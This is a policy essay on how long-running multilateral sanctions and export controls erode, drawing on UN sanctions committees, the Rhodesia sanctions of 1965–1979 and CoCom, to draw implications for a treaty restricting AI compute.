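# Sanctions fatigue: how enforcement of long-running international sanctions has eroded, and what that implies for a treaty restricting AI compute

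## How multilateral sanctions are enforced and what their erosion consists of

International sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance, travel or diplomatic contact that states place on a government, an armed group or a person. They are multilateral when many states apply them together, either because the United Nations Security Council obliges them to or because a group of states has agreed to act outside the UN. Some last for decades. UN sanctions on Somalia began in 1992 and continue today, though they now target the armed group al-Shabaab. When sanctions last this long, the rules can remain legally in force while the states applying them stop searching ships, exempt their own companies or ignore a neighbour's smuggling. A treaty restricting AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, would depend on the same kind of national enforcement for just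 as long.

### From a resolution to a customs officer

The UN Security Council's power to impose sanctions comes from Article 41 of the UN Charter, which is part of Chapter VII, the chapter on threats to peace. Article 41 lists some measures short of armed force and allows others of that kind, according to *UN Sanctions* (2013), a guide by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council. A resolution passes if nine of the fifteen members vote for it and none of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) vetoes it (Galbraith 2021). A Chapter VII decision binds every UN member.

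The UN Security Council has no customs service, police or criminal courts, so each government has to turn a sanctions resolution into domestic law and enforce it. In the United States, the president does this by order under a 1945 statute. The European Union adopts regulations that apply directly in its member states, whose own authorities investigate and prosecute violations. Customs officers check cargo manifests against a list of banned goods, and their superiors decide how many containers to open. In July 2013, Panama enforced the arms embargo on North Korea by searching a ship sailing there from Cuba, and found fighter jets and other banned arms.

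The Council leaves the daily running of each regime to a sanctions committee of all fifteen members. A non-permanent member usually chairs it, according to a fact sheet by the United Nations (2023). The committee keeps the list of sanctioned people and companies, grants exemptions and receives reports of violations. It decides by consensus, usually under a procedure that passes a proposal if no member objects within five days. Every member therefore has a veto, including the ten elected members, which have no veto in the Council itself. A state that loses in committee can force a vote in the full Council, as the United States did to get four people onto the Sudan list.

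Panels of experts investigate suspected sanctions violations. Kapoor (2024), in *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*, traces these panels to the 1990s, when committees found that they could not follow arms shipments from offices in New York. In 1995 the Council sent a commission to investigate breaches of the arms embargo on Rwanda, which states had hardly enforced until then. Five years later a panel on Angola publicly named companies and sitting heads of state as violators. Panel members are consultants on contracts of about a year, and they make recommendations to the committee, which decides whether to act. They cannot compel anyone to testify or hand over documents, and in 2016 the panel on North Korea reported that about 40% of its requests to governments had gone unanswered.

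A sponsor (a state that proposed the sanctions and leads their enforcement) can also impose secondary sanctions of its own, which penalise third countries or their firms for dealing with the target. For example, a foreign bank that handles the target's payments may lose access to dollars. No UN body can do this, and the threat works only if others cannot do without the sponsor's market or currency.

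Coalition sanctions outside the UN lack most of this chain. They do not bind outsiders, and they have no common committee or panel. No permanent member of the Security Council can veto them, but only politics keeps partners from leaving. Enforcement is also divided among many bodies. Chatham House, a London research institute, counts four British departments involved, a similar spread of agencies in Washington, and 27 national systems in the EU, where the larger trading states are better equipped than the rest.

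### Fatigue and the four kinds of erosion

Sanctions fatigue is the decline over time in states' willingness to bear the burden of enforcing sanctions. This willingness is hard to observe. Fatigue is one of several causes of erosion, which is the observable weakening of a sanctions regime's rules, its monitoring, its enforcement against violators or the compliance of third states. For example, Russia blocked the renewal of the Mali sanctions in August 2023. *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions*, a 2024 analysis by Ungar for the International Crisis Group, which studies armed conflict, reports that Western diplomats saw this as retaliation against a panel that had documented abuses involving the Russian military company Wagner. If they were right, Russia acted to get rid of the investigators rather than out of fatigue.

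Sanctions rules erode when the Council or the sponsors narrow them even though the target has not met their demands. This erosion appears in successive texts as new exemptions, shorter lists and dropped duties. In 2022, for instance, African members of the Council, backed by China and Russia, got it to drop the requirement that the Congolese army notify the UN when it moved weapons around the country. Some narrowing, however, rewards progress by the target. In 2023 the Council lifted its arms embargo on Somalia but kept one on al-Shabaab, after the Secretary-General had reported progress on benchmarks, the published conditions for easing a sanctions regime.

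Vote counts can show that support for sanctions is weakening before any text changes. The South Sudan embargo was renewed in 2024 with nine votes, the minimum, and Ungar thought Pakistan's arrival on the Council might end it. Pakistan and five other members did abstain in May 2026, but the renewal again received exactly nine votes (Alacaci, 2026, *UN Security Council renews South Sudan sanctions*).

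Monitoring erodes when fewer people do it, or when they may not publish what they find. Signs of this include vacant posts, unanswered letters, late reports and committees that do not meet. Because most committees need consensus to publish, a single member can block a report, and the 2011 reports on North Korea and Sudan had still not appeared two years later. Members can also place "holds" on the appointment of particular experts. In 2026, Council members could not agree on who should chair the committees, the longest such deadlock since the practice of agreeing on chairs began in 1979, according to *UN director warns of record institutional impasse in Security Council* (Gungor, 2026). When a panel closes, the number of reported violations falls whether or not the actual number does, which can mislead anyone studying the erosion of sanctions.

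Enforcement against violators erodes when known breaches go unpunished. Showing this requires comparing the number of documented breaches with the number of seizures, prosecutions, fines and new listings, because an absence of convictions could also mean that nobody is smuggling. Security Council Report made a rough comparison of this kind for 2012. The Congo committee listed four people and two entities for violence against civilians, but no other committee listed anyone for this, despite widespread reports of such violence in Darfur and elsewhere. The pattern is called selective tolerance when the unpunished violators are allies of a sponsor or neighbours of the target.

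Trade statistics, flight and shipping records and panel findings show whether third states comply. In May 2026 the panel on Libya reported continuous breaches of the arms embargo and named Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Türkiye among the states responsible, according to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026). Pakistan was then a member of the Security Council, and therefore of the committee that oversees the embargo.

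Whether a sanctions regime achieves its purpose depends on what it is meant to prevent, as well as on how much it leaks. An embargo that stops sixty rifles in every hundred may still keep a militia too weak to take a city. The same rate of leakage would defeat an embargo meant to deny the target a weapon design, which has to get through only once. The Crisis Group judges that the embargo on South Sudan, despite its gaps, kept some legitimate dealers away and prevented rival groups from rearming. It also credits the arms embargo on North Korea with some seizures, but the nuclear programme went ahead.

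### Why a government stops enforcing

Enforcement costs money every year, while much of the benefit goes to other countries. An inequality captures the choice. A government keeps enforcing while

s × B > T + P

Here B is the expected yearly benefit of this government's enforcement to all participating states combined. It equals the value of success multiplied by how much this government's enforcement raises the chance of success. The government's own share of B is s, T is the trade it gives up, and P is what it spends on inspectors, licensing and prosecutions.

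Suppose that success would be worth $10 billion a year to all participants together, that enforcement by one port state raises the chance of success by five percentage points, and that this state receives a tenth of the benefit. B is then $500 million, and the state's share is $50 million. If it loses $30 million in trade (T) and spends $10 million on policing (P), it enforces. If the lost trade grows to $45 million, it stops, although its enforcement is still worth $500 million to the group. Real governments do not calculate this way, and the exporters who lose trade usually lobby harder than the public that gains security. Over a long regime, however, B shrinks as the target finds other suppliers, and P rises as smugglers learn. The target's neighbours tend to lose the most trade. In 1973 the Council acknowledged the "special economic hardships" that the sanctions on Rhodesia had caused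 Zambia.

The risk of punishment adds a term on the side of compliance:

s × B + q × F > T + P

where q is the chance that someone detects a breach and F is what detection would cost, whether through secondary sanctions or plain embarrassment. Weaker monitoring lowers q and weaker enforcement lowers F, so erosion in either can spread to the compliance of third states.

T also depends on what other states do, because each state that joins the embargo raises the reward for staying out or for leaving later. Suppose a good costs its sellers $100 a unit, and the target's demand is given by price = 200 − Q, with Q in thousands of units. Sellers from non-complying states, m in all, share this market, and each chooses how much to sell in view of what the others sell (the Cournot model, a standard account of competition among a few firms). The price is then 100 + 100/(m + 1) dollars, and each seller's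 profit is (100/(m + 1))² thousand dollars. With ten sellers, the target pays about $109 a unit and each seller makes about $83,000. With two, the price is about $133 and each makes about $1.1 million. A lone defector charges $150 and makes $2.5 million, about thirty times what it made when ten were selling.

Chatham House describes a similar pattern in practice, with state-linked investors from elsewhere acquiring assets in Russia or Iran when sanctions bar Western companies from them. The target's rulers can also collect the premium. Annan and Mahbubani, in *Rethinking Sanctions*, recall that Haiti's military government facilitated a black-market oil trade across the Dominican border during the embargo of 1993 and 1994.

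Two factors still favor compliance. A lone defector is easier to spot, which raises q. And if the target needs only one supplier, the compliance of the last state to comply matters most, so its B may be large. Whether these factors outweigh a thirtyfold profit depends on how much that state cares about the purpose of the sanctions, and the last holdout is often the state that cares least.

### End dates and the veto

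UN Security Council sanctions without an end date stay in force until the Council adopts a resolution lifting them. That takes nine votes and no veto, so one permanent member can keep the sanctions in place against the wishes of the other fourteen members, a power international lawyers call the reverse veto.

The panels that monitor sanctions expire unless the Security Council renews them, normally every year. A permanent member can use its veto to keep sanctions from being lifted, but it can also veto the renewal of the panel that monitors them. Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel in March 2024. In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the Iran panel, which eleven Council members had supported (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). Britain's ambassador said the Iran sanctions remained fully in force, which Russia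 and China deny.

Many regimes mix the two designs. In Yemen, the asset freeze and travel ban lapse in November 2027 unless the Council renews them, the panel's mandate runs a month longer, and the arms embargo has no comparable annual deadline, according to Libnanews' *Yemen* (2026). Sudan's sanctions were open-ended until 2023, when the Council agreed to give them an end date. In the autumn of 2026, its members could not agree on a US proposal to extend the embargo from Darfur to the whole country, and they renewed the regime for one month and then for another two, according to UA.News' *UN Security Council extends Sudan sanctions until 11 December* (2026). When measures have an expiry date, a single veto of their renewal ends them, as happened in Mali.

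This is why states argue hard over sunset clauses. Supporters say that sanctions work best soon after adoption and that a deadline makes the Council answer for them. Opponents say that the political will to renew is hard to assemble a second time. Both may be right, but a sunset clause also lets any permanent member end the sanctions by vetoing their renewal, whereas sanctions without one continue until the Council votes to lift them, which any permanent member can veto. In March 2024 the United States and its allies rejected a Russian proposal to put an end date on the North Korea sanctions.

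### Targeted sanctions and resolution 2664

The early regimes on Rhodesia and Iraq were comprehensive, cutting off nearly all trade. The humanitarian harm in Iraq discredited that approach, and by 2013 all thirteen UN regimes in force were targeted. They consisted of arms embargoes, asset freezes, travel bans, diplomatic measures and bans on single commodities such as Somali charcoal.

Targeting changes both costs in the inequality for the states that have to enforce sanctions. T falls because most trade continues. P can rise because an officer who once turned back everything must now check whether a particular pump, chemical or shareholder is on a list. The Council faced this problem with Yemen in November 2026, when it gave itself until 11 January 2027 to decide on measures against chemical components that both ordinary industry and the Houthi movement's weapons makers could use.

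Aid agencies had a related difficulty with asset freezes, since paying a port fee or a local supplier could put money in a listed person's hands. Exemptions varied by regime, and some required case-by-case approval. Resolution 2664, which the United States and Ireland championed in 2022, created a standing exemption from all UN asset freezes for humanitarian aid and the goods and services needed to deliver it. It does not loosen arms embargoes, and Chatham House points out that it does not cover unilateral sanctions.

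A carve-out like this narrows the rules, but it is not a sign of fatigue and may even prolong a sanctions regime by removing a reason to abandon it. The United States has not applied that reasoning to weapons. In November 2026, when the Council put a first end date on some of the arms measures against al-Shabaab, the US delegation warned that "every exception, carve-out, or loosening of language weakens the embargo", according to Mereja's *UN Security Council renews al-Shabaab sanctions on Somalia*.

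### The sceptics' case

China and Russia often describe the UN sanctions they dislike as instruments of Western power. This claim has some support, since Britain, France and the United States led the drafting of resolutions on twelve of the fourteen regimes in 2024. China and Russia also argue that sanctions obstruct diplomacy and hurt civilians, especially in North Korea. They accept only the Security Council as a legitimate source of economic coercion and condemn what they call "unilateral coercive measures", but in practice they often treat UN sanctions as an intrusion on sovereignty too.

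African diplomats complain more specifically that Western members fail to consult them properly on how sanctions affect their region, and they say African regional organisations should lead. They object most to arms embargoes that restrict governments fighting rebels. South Sudan's representative told the Council in May 2026 that the embargo limits the state's ability to protect civilians and secure its borders. Diplomats from the Global South also say that Western powers protect their allies, and that the United States would never allow penalties on Israel for ignoring Council resolutions on Gaza.

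Some of this complaint is plainly convenient. Russia accepted a passing reference to Eritrea in the Somalia resolutions every year from 2009, then threatened a veto over it in 2023, after Eritrea had begun to side with Moscow in votes on Ukraine. But the African members do not simply follow Moscow. They refused Mali's request to end the sanctions on it in August 2023, and Ghana broke with the other two in 2022 to save the embargo on South Sudan. Their complaint also fits the inequality. A state that had no say in a regime's aims, and sees them as someone else's, will value its own share of the benefit at close to zero. Even a small loss of trade is then enough reason for it to stop inspecting cargo.

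## How sponsors exempted themselves from the Rhodesia sanctions (1965–1979)

The white settler government of Southern Rhodesia, a self-governing British colony whose people were more than 95% black, declared independence on 11 November 1965 to avoid majority rule. Britain would not send troops and instead sponsored UN sanctions, with American support. Over the next fourteen years, both countries broke sanctions they had voted for.

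The Security Council tightened those rules in three steps, described in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's history of the American debate, *Executive-Legislative Consultation on Foreign Policy* (1982). Resolution 217, adopted nine days after the declaration, was voluntary and asked states to stop sending Rhodesia oil. Resolution 232 of December 1966 required them to stop buying Rhodesia's main exports, including tobacco, chrome and asbestos, and to stop selling it arms and oil. In May 1968, after Rhodesia had executed several Africans whom the Crown had reprieved, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 253, which banned nearly all trade and created a sanctions committee.

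Rhodesia was landlocked, so the embargo depended on its neighbours. South Africa and Portugal, which ruled Mozambique, both refused to apply it. Both governed black majorities themselves, and the success of the sanctions would have threatened them, so their share of the benefit in the earlier inequality was negative. In March 1970, African states proposed extending the sanctions to both countries, but Britain and the United States vetoed the resolution, the first American veto in the Security Council. The veto shielded friendly violators, much as American waivers later shielded allies that traded with Iraq.

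### The Beira patrol

Before 1965, Rhodesia's crude oil came through a pipeline from the Mozambican port of Beira to a refinery at Umtali. Britain cut off its own oil supplies to Rhodesia in December 1965, and a month later Prime Minister Harold Wilson predicted that the rebellion might end "within a matter of weeks rather than months". *The Beira Patrol* (Mobley, 2002), a history drawn from declassified British papers, quotes his intelligence advisers as saying in October 1965 that even a full trade embargo would not cripple Rhodesia's economy.

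In April 1966 the Greek tanker *Joanna V* sailed into Beira in view of a British frigate, which could not use force because Greece had refused permission to divert the ship. Four days later the UN Security Council adopted resolution 221, which authorised only Britain to use force to stop tankers carrying oil for Rhodesia to Beira. The Royal Navy kept up the patrol until 1975, usually with two warships on station, which required six in rotation.

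The refinery stayed shut, and Denis Healey, the defence secretary, told Parliament that the patrol was "wholly effective" because it had cut the most direct oil route (Hansard, 1967). But a year earlier, the government had estimated that 220,000 gallons a day were already reaching Rhodesia, more than the 200,000 it needed under strict rationing. The oil came by rail from Lourenço Marques, Mozambique's other large port, and by road from South Africa.

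Closing both Mozambican ports would have taken six or seven frigates on station. The navy calculated that closing South Africa's ports as well would take seven aircraft carriers and at least sixty frigates. The Defence Ministry repeatedly asked to end the patrol, but the Foreign Office refused because withdrawal would look like giving up on sanctions. Britain's largest and most visible spending therefore went on a route that Rhodesia's suppliers had already abandoned. The patrol did force the suppliers onto longer and more expensive routes, and David Owen defended it on those grounds as foreign secretary in 1978.

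### What British ministers knew about the oil

Owen appointed the lawyer Thomas Bingham in 1977 to find out how the oil had reached Rhodesia. African governments were pressing the matter. Papers in the Anti-Apartheid Movement Archives quote President Kaunda of Zambia telling the oil companies to choose between Ian Smith, Rhodesia's prime minister, and cooperation with Africa.

Owen presented Bingham's findings to the Commons (Hansard, 1978). Until late 1967 ministers mainly blamed a French company. They then began to suspect Shell and BP, and the Commonwealth Secretary met the directors of both. Under a swap arrangement, the French company Total supplied Rhodesia, and Shell and BP compensated Total with oil in South Africa. This removed Shell Mozambique, a British-registered company subject to British law, from the supply line, while Rhodesia went on receiving its oil. Owen later wrote in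 The Insider, a Zimbabwean news outlet, that the companies had told the British government about the swap in full in 1968, and that the government had taken no steps to consider prosecution.

How widely this was known remained in dispute. In a Commons speech (*Harold Wilson*, 1978), Wilson maintained that three prime ministers, five foreign secretaries and nine energy ministers had known nothing of the continuing supply. If his claim covers the swap, the companies' disclosure reached only the few ministers and officials who dealt with them. Lord Thomson, the Commonwealth Secretary at the time, was willing to give evidence again, according to Hansard's *Special Commission on Oil Sanctions*. In 1979 the new Conservative government decided against a further inquiry, as a list of its files at the Margaret Thatcher Foundation shows.

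The swap lapsed in 1971, and British subsidiaries apparently went back to supplying Rhodesia directly. The companies' London offices learned of this only in 1974 and did not tell the government. In 1976 South Africa's state oil company took over the deliveries. It compensated the British subsidiaries with customers inside South Africa, using a formula based on their previous sales to Rhodesia. That arrangement was still running when Bingham finished his report.

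Owen argued that a British withdrawal would have changed little, because other companies would have filled the gap. In 1970 Esso had offered to supply the whole Rhodesian market at a heavy discount. Rhodesia declined, probably because it felt safer with several suppliers. This resembles the earlier Cournot example when there are many suppliers and the target pays almost no premium. But every company could have made the same excuse, and Britain was the state that had asked other states to stop supplying Rhodesia.

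South Africa could also have supplied Rhodesia from its own reserves and coal-based fuel, so stopping the companies would not have been enough without pressure on South Africa. Britain had large trade and investments there, and its governments ruled out an economic confrontation unless other Western countries shared the cost, which none offered to do.

### The Byrd Amendment

Congress created the American exemption through a clause that Senator Harry F. Byrd Jr. of Virginia attached to a military spending bill in 1971. The clause, which did not name Rhodesia, barred the president from banning imports of a strategic material from a non-communist country while the United States was buying the same material from a communist one. In practice, it applied to chromium, which steelmakers need for stainless steel. Rhodesia had the world's second-largest deposits, and the main alternative supplier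 was the Soviet Union.

Supporters of the exemption argued that the sanctions made American defence industries depend on the Soviet Union, the country's chief adversary. *The Byrd Amendment*, by the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, warns that an embargo would force the country to buy its chrome from South Africa and the Soviet Union. A witness from Colt Industries, which owned a steelmaker, testified that recent Soviet ore had a titanium content similar to that of Rhodesian ore, which suggested that the Soviet Union was reselling Rhodesian ore. He admitted that the evidence was circumstantial, and a US Geological Survey test suggested otherwise, but many members of Congress believed him. The State Department replied that industry stocks, other suppliers and the national stockpile could meet the need for chrome.

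The State Department brought fewer resources to the argument than the companies did. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, one State Department liaison officer handled Rhodesia, along with other duties. The department sent office directors to the House hearings, while the companies sent the chairman of Foote Mineral, a division president from Union Carbide, and vice-presidents from Colt and Allegheny Ludlum Steel. (Chip companies have since lobbied against controls on AI chips with similar energy.) Many members also suspected that the White House did not mind if the amendment passed. The House rejected a motion to delete it by 251 to 100, and President Nixon signed the bill in November.

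Elmer Staats, the head of Congress's audit office, reported in *Implementation of Economic Sanctions Against Rhodesia* (1977) that American companies imported about $150 million of Rhodesian strategic materials between January 1972 and October 1976, mainly chrome ore, ferrochrome (a semi-finished alloy for steelmaking) and nickel. That is roughly $31 million a year, or about 5% of Rhodesia's exports.

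The amendment's effect on enforcement mattered more than the money. A Commerce Department official cited the amendment as one reason his office did little about violations. The Treasury, which had three investigators for the work, refused to enforce the sanctions more strictly than other countries did. Two firms that pleaded guilty to conspiring to build a $50 million fertiliser plant in Rhodesia received fines totalling $125,000, or 0.25% of the plant's cost.

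Opponents tried repeatedly to repeal the amendment. The Senate voted for repeal in December 1973, but supporters of repeal in the House doubted they had enough votes and never brought it to the floor. A lawsuit on behalf of Black members of Congress and Zimbabwean exiles, described in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Diggs v. Schultz*, also failed. In September 1975 the House defeated another repeal bill by 209 votes to 187. The Congressional Record (1975) shows that on the same day a congressman recommended to his colleagues a pamphlet against repeal from a group he believed represented stainless steel producers.

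By then the amendment was hurting part of the industry that had asked for it. Rhodesia had begun selling ferrochrome as well as ore, competing with American producers. Two years after Foote's chairman testified for lifting the ban, the record of a 1973 U.S. House hearing included an item headed "Foote To Leave Ferrochrome Marketplace". President Carter strongly backed repeal when he took office in 1977. In March, *Public Law 95-12* (1977) halted the chrome imports and required certificates of origin for steel products, since Rhodesian chrome could otherwise arrive inside foreign steel. The law also let the president suspend the ban, according to notes on the statute at OpenJurist.

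### Rhodesia's trade by year

The UN sanctions committee estimated how much Rhodesian tobacco and asbestos reached world markets, including goods that were probably shipped with South African or Mozambican papers. Staats reprints these estimates with counts of visitors to Rhodesia.

| Year | Tobacco (thousand tonnes) | Asbestos (thousand tonnes) | Visitors (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 87.0 | 126.7 | 343 |
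| 1966 | 48.0 | 88.6 | – |
| 1967 | 27.8 | 116.5 | – |
| 1968 | 21.0 | 107.7 | – |
| 1969 | 27.8 | 123.5 | – |
| 1970 | 32.8 | 120.9 | 364 |
| 1971 | 28.3 | 114.9 | 394 |
| 1972 | 33.0 | 104.2 | 405 |
| 1973 | 39.5 | 150.2 | 288 |
| 1974 | 20.0 | 246.6 | 273 |
| 1975 | – | – | 285 |

The export volume of tobacco, the most important export, fell by three-quarters by 1968 and never recovered to half its earlier level. Asbestos exports fell for a year, were close to their old level by 1969 and had nearly doubled by 1974. The sanctions had the most effect in the first three years, when they were voluntary or partial, and the effect then faded for asbestos and partly for tobacco. The 1974 drop in tobacco exports may not be real, since the committee thought stocks held in Rhodesia allowed for much larger hidden sales.

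By 1974 most of Rhodesia's exports went undeclared. The UN estimated them at $600 million that year, but countries declared only $64 million of imports from Rhodesia. About $250 million went to South Africa and its customs partners, and nearly $290 million was sold on world markets as if it came from Rhodesia's neighbours. The United States declared $19.4 million of imports, second only to Malawi.

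### Mozambique and South Africa change position

These figures stop just before Rhodesia's position worsened. Mozambique became independent in June 1975 under a movement that had fought its own guerrilla war against Portugal. The new government promised that no oil would cross its territory to Rhodesia, and Britain ended the Beira patrol. In March 1976 Mozambique closed the border altogether, giving up the large fees its railways and ports had earned from Rhodesian freight. Unlike Portugal, which had stood to lose if the sanctions succeeded, the new government stood to gain, because it wanted majority rule in Rhodesia and was already sheltering ZANU, one of the two Rhodesian guerrilla movements.

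Rhodesia now depended on South Africa for nearly all its access to the sea. South Africa still did not apply the sanctions, and its state oil company took over the fuel deliveries in 1976. But South Africa's prime minister, John Vorster, feared a wider war on his border and pressed Smith to settle. In September 1976, after talks with Vorster and the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, Smith accepted majority rule within two years. A conference in Geneva then deadlocked over the timetable. Because South Africa was Rhodesia's last open route, it could extract a concession by threatening to join the embargo.

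Western enforcement also recovered. British prosecutions rose after Labour returned to office in 1974. In April 1976 the Council extended the sanctions to insurance and franchising, and the US Treasury told American companies to end their hotel and car-rental franchises in Rhodesia. In 1978 Shell and BP told Owen that they had ended the South African compensation scheme.

### Sanctions, the war and the settlement of 1979

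The guerrilla war, which escalated at the end of 1972, probably did more than the sanctions to make the white government settle. Visitor numbers rose under sanctions until 1972, then fell 29% in 1973. The Conservative MP Douglas Hurd, just back from Rhodesia, told the Commons that its people had found a way of living with sanctions but not with the war (Hansard, 1978). By then, 900 of the country's 3,000 primary schools had closed and about half the country was under martial law.

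Owen defended the sanctions but claimed only that they had steadily weakened the economy and were one pressure among several. He said their failure to bring majority rule peacefully had encouraged Africans to take up arms. The timing of Smith's concessions does not show how much the sanctions and the guerrilla war each contributed, because Mozambique's independence strengthened both by closing the trade routes and giving the guerrillas safer bases.

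The sanctions more clearly influenced the kind of settlement that followed. In March 1978 Smith and three African leaders inside Rhodesia agreed to hold elections that would produce a black prime minister but leave whites with strong guarantees. The House Foreign Affairs Committee reports that Smith apparently hoped this would persuade some countries to lift the sanctions. Bishop Abel Muzorewa won the election in April 1979, but the guerrilla movements did not take part and the war went on.

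Congress then passed a law ending American sanctions by 15 November unless the president found that this would harm the national interest. Carter kept them for another month. Margaret Thatcher, whom many expected to recognise Muzorewa, instead called all the parties to a conference at Lancaster House in London. With the sanctions still in force, Muzorewa had not gained the recognition and open trade that the internal deal was meant to bring, so he had a reason to negotiate with the guerrillas. The parties signed an agreement on 21 December 1979, and the Security Council lifted the sanctions the same day. Robert Mugabe, the leader of ZANU, won the election that followed.

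## How CoCom's list of controlled technology shrank (1949–1994)

From January 1950 to March 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to withhold strategic technology from the Soviet bloc and China. The sanctions on Rhodesia were broken by their own sponsors, even though they bound every UN member. CoCom's members seldom defied its rules openly, although the arrangement was informal, with no treaty and no binding obligations. They mostly loosened the rules by agreement.

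CoCom grew out of Western military planning. NATO could not match the Soviet bloc in troops and decided in the early 1950s to rely on better weapons, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). That advantage would last only if the technology behind the weapons stayed in the West.

American aid held CoCom together at first. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), a study for Congress, reports that in 1949 US aid to Western Europe came to $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's trade with the East came to $1.8 billion. By 1955 the aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and the trade had grown to nearly $2.5 billion. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to communist states, but the United States never carried out the threat.

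### Lists, unanimity and exceptions

CoCom had separate lists for munitions, nuclear materials, and industrial goods with possible military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members argued mainly about the industrial list. They agreed not to sell most of the goods on it without CoCom's permission. They could sell others in limited quantities, or freely if they tracked the end use and reported the sale. Delegates reviewed the lists every few years.

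A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to persuade its government to ask CoCom for a one-time exception. Delegates met every week in Paris to consider these requests, and a single objection was enough to block one.

One objection could also keep an item on the list, much as one veto can keep open-ended UN sanctions in force. *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (National Academies, 1987) warned that members who wanted the item removed might then accept the control in name but enforce it laxly. It argued for keeping the unanimity rule for adding items but dropping it for removing them.

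CoCom could not punish anyone, and a member could go ahead with a sale that the others had refused by declaring a "national interest exception". A State Department official told OTA that this had happened only about twelve times in thirty years. Governments more often kept awkward sales off the agenda, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China.

Secrecy made it easier for governments to defend their membership at home. Kempe and Lachica (1984) reported in *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc* that CoCom's headquarters had no nameplate and no entry in the Paris telephone directory. West German officials thought that a formal organisation would probably collapse, because France would not acknowledge it publicly and parliaments would have to debate the embargo.

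### The list cuts of the 1950s and the China differential

CoCom did not publish its list, but two researchers, Cupitt and McIntyre, estimated its length from national lists and interviews. OTA reprints their figures.

| Date | Items under embargo |
|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| March 1954 | 265 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
| March 1958 | 181 |
| July 1958 | 118 |
| August 1965 | 161 |
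| September 1972 | 151 |
| March 1976 | 149 |

The list more than tripled during the Korean War, and members made their largest cut to it a year after the armistice. In the same round, they reduced the list of goods under quantity limits from 90 items to 20 and put another 60 on a watch list, according to Hansard (1954). Members cut the list again in 1958 after five months of argument, in which the United States gave way to allies who wanted the trade, according to Time's *Cutting the List*.

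According to a later CIA paper, the controls loosened gradually up to 1979 because members wanted to sell the goods, the Soviet Union was learning to make them itself, and more countries outside CoCom could supply them. Only the first reason is close to sanctions fatigue. The other two made each control less useful, so a government might have dropped a control even if it cared as much as ever about Soviet weapons.

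During the Korean War, CoCom's members set stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union, under a separate China Committee. The gap between the two lists became known as the China differential. It widened in 1954, when members shortened the Soviet list (Kalijarvi, 1957, *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*).

The differential did little to keep goods from China, which could obtain many of them through other countries. The CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957) estimates that abolishing the differential would save China about $35 million a year in transport costs and premium payments. Members were already going around it by making freer use of exceptions that they had to report only after the sale. In 1956, all exceptions for China reached $79 million. China also pressed Japan to drop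 the controls by refusing to sell it coal and iron ore.

In May 1957 France proposed ending the differential, under which China faced stricter controls than the Soviet bloc, within a year. The United States offered a shorter China list with tighter controls on what remained, then accepted a compromise that a majority supported but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected. On 30 May the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the Commons that Britain would apply the same lists to China and the Soviet bloc (Hansard (1957)). He expected most of the others to follow, and the differential disappeared that year. The unanimity rule had protected the stricter list only until an important member announced that it would stop applying that list.

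### Exceptions under détente

The list hardly changed between 1965 and 1976, but the controls still eroded because members allowed far more sales of the goods on it. OTA reports that the value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, roughly a tenfold increase after inflation. Computers made up 63% of the 1977 total.

CoCom refused few requests for exceptions. It considered 1,380 in 1974 and turned down 12. In 1977 it considered 1,087, approved 836 and refused 31, with most of the rest still pending. These counts understate the effect of the veto, because governments could withdraw a request before it failed. In 1976 they withdrew 36 requests worth $187 million, more than the total value of the exceptions CoCom approved that year.

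The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused in 1977. It also asked for more exceptions than any other member, with 419 requests that year, partly because American companies led the world in computers. Its allies suspected that it was delaying their sales to help its own exporters. The National Academies panel later looked for evidence of this and found none, but American reviews were slow. Under CoCom's rules, decisions were due within 18 days, and congressional auditors found that some US officials did not know about the deadline.

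Enforcement was uneven too. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) describes how the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied in 1976 to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then reversed its decision because a French company was selling similar presses, and asked CoCom to approve the sale. France had never asked CoCom's permission for its sales and did not admit to them, so CoCom rejected the American request. Cyril Bath, which had followed the rules, lost the order, and the Soviet Union bought French presses instead.

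### Tightening after the invasion of Afghanistan

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for Soviet purchases of embargoed goods. In January 1982 CoCom held its first high-level meeting in 25 years. Its members later added semiconductor manufacturing equipment, robotics, some machine tools and software to the list. They also improved the Paris office, which had about a dozen permanent staff and had once copied its reports on a hand-cranked duplicating machine.

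The recovery came during a recession and a bitter dispute over American attempts to block a Siberian gas pipeline. The National Academies panel attributed it to a shared belief that Soviet purchases of Western technology were a military threat. The panel judged CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect", with the weakest controls on goods that went first to countries outside the group, where few members checked what happened to them. The United States required its own approval for many re-exports, even from allied countries, but the allies resented this and would not help enforce it.

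### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

Two companies broke CoCom's rules while it was tightening them. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, contracted to supply the Soviet Union with four machines for milling ship propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, provided the computers that guided the cutting tools. The machines cost $17.4 million and could shape propellers 30 feet across, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*. They moved their tools along nine axes at once, so they could cut smoother blades for quieter submarines.

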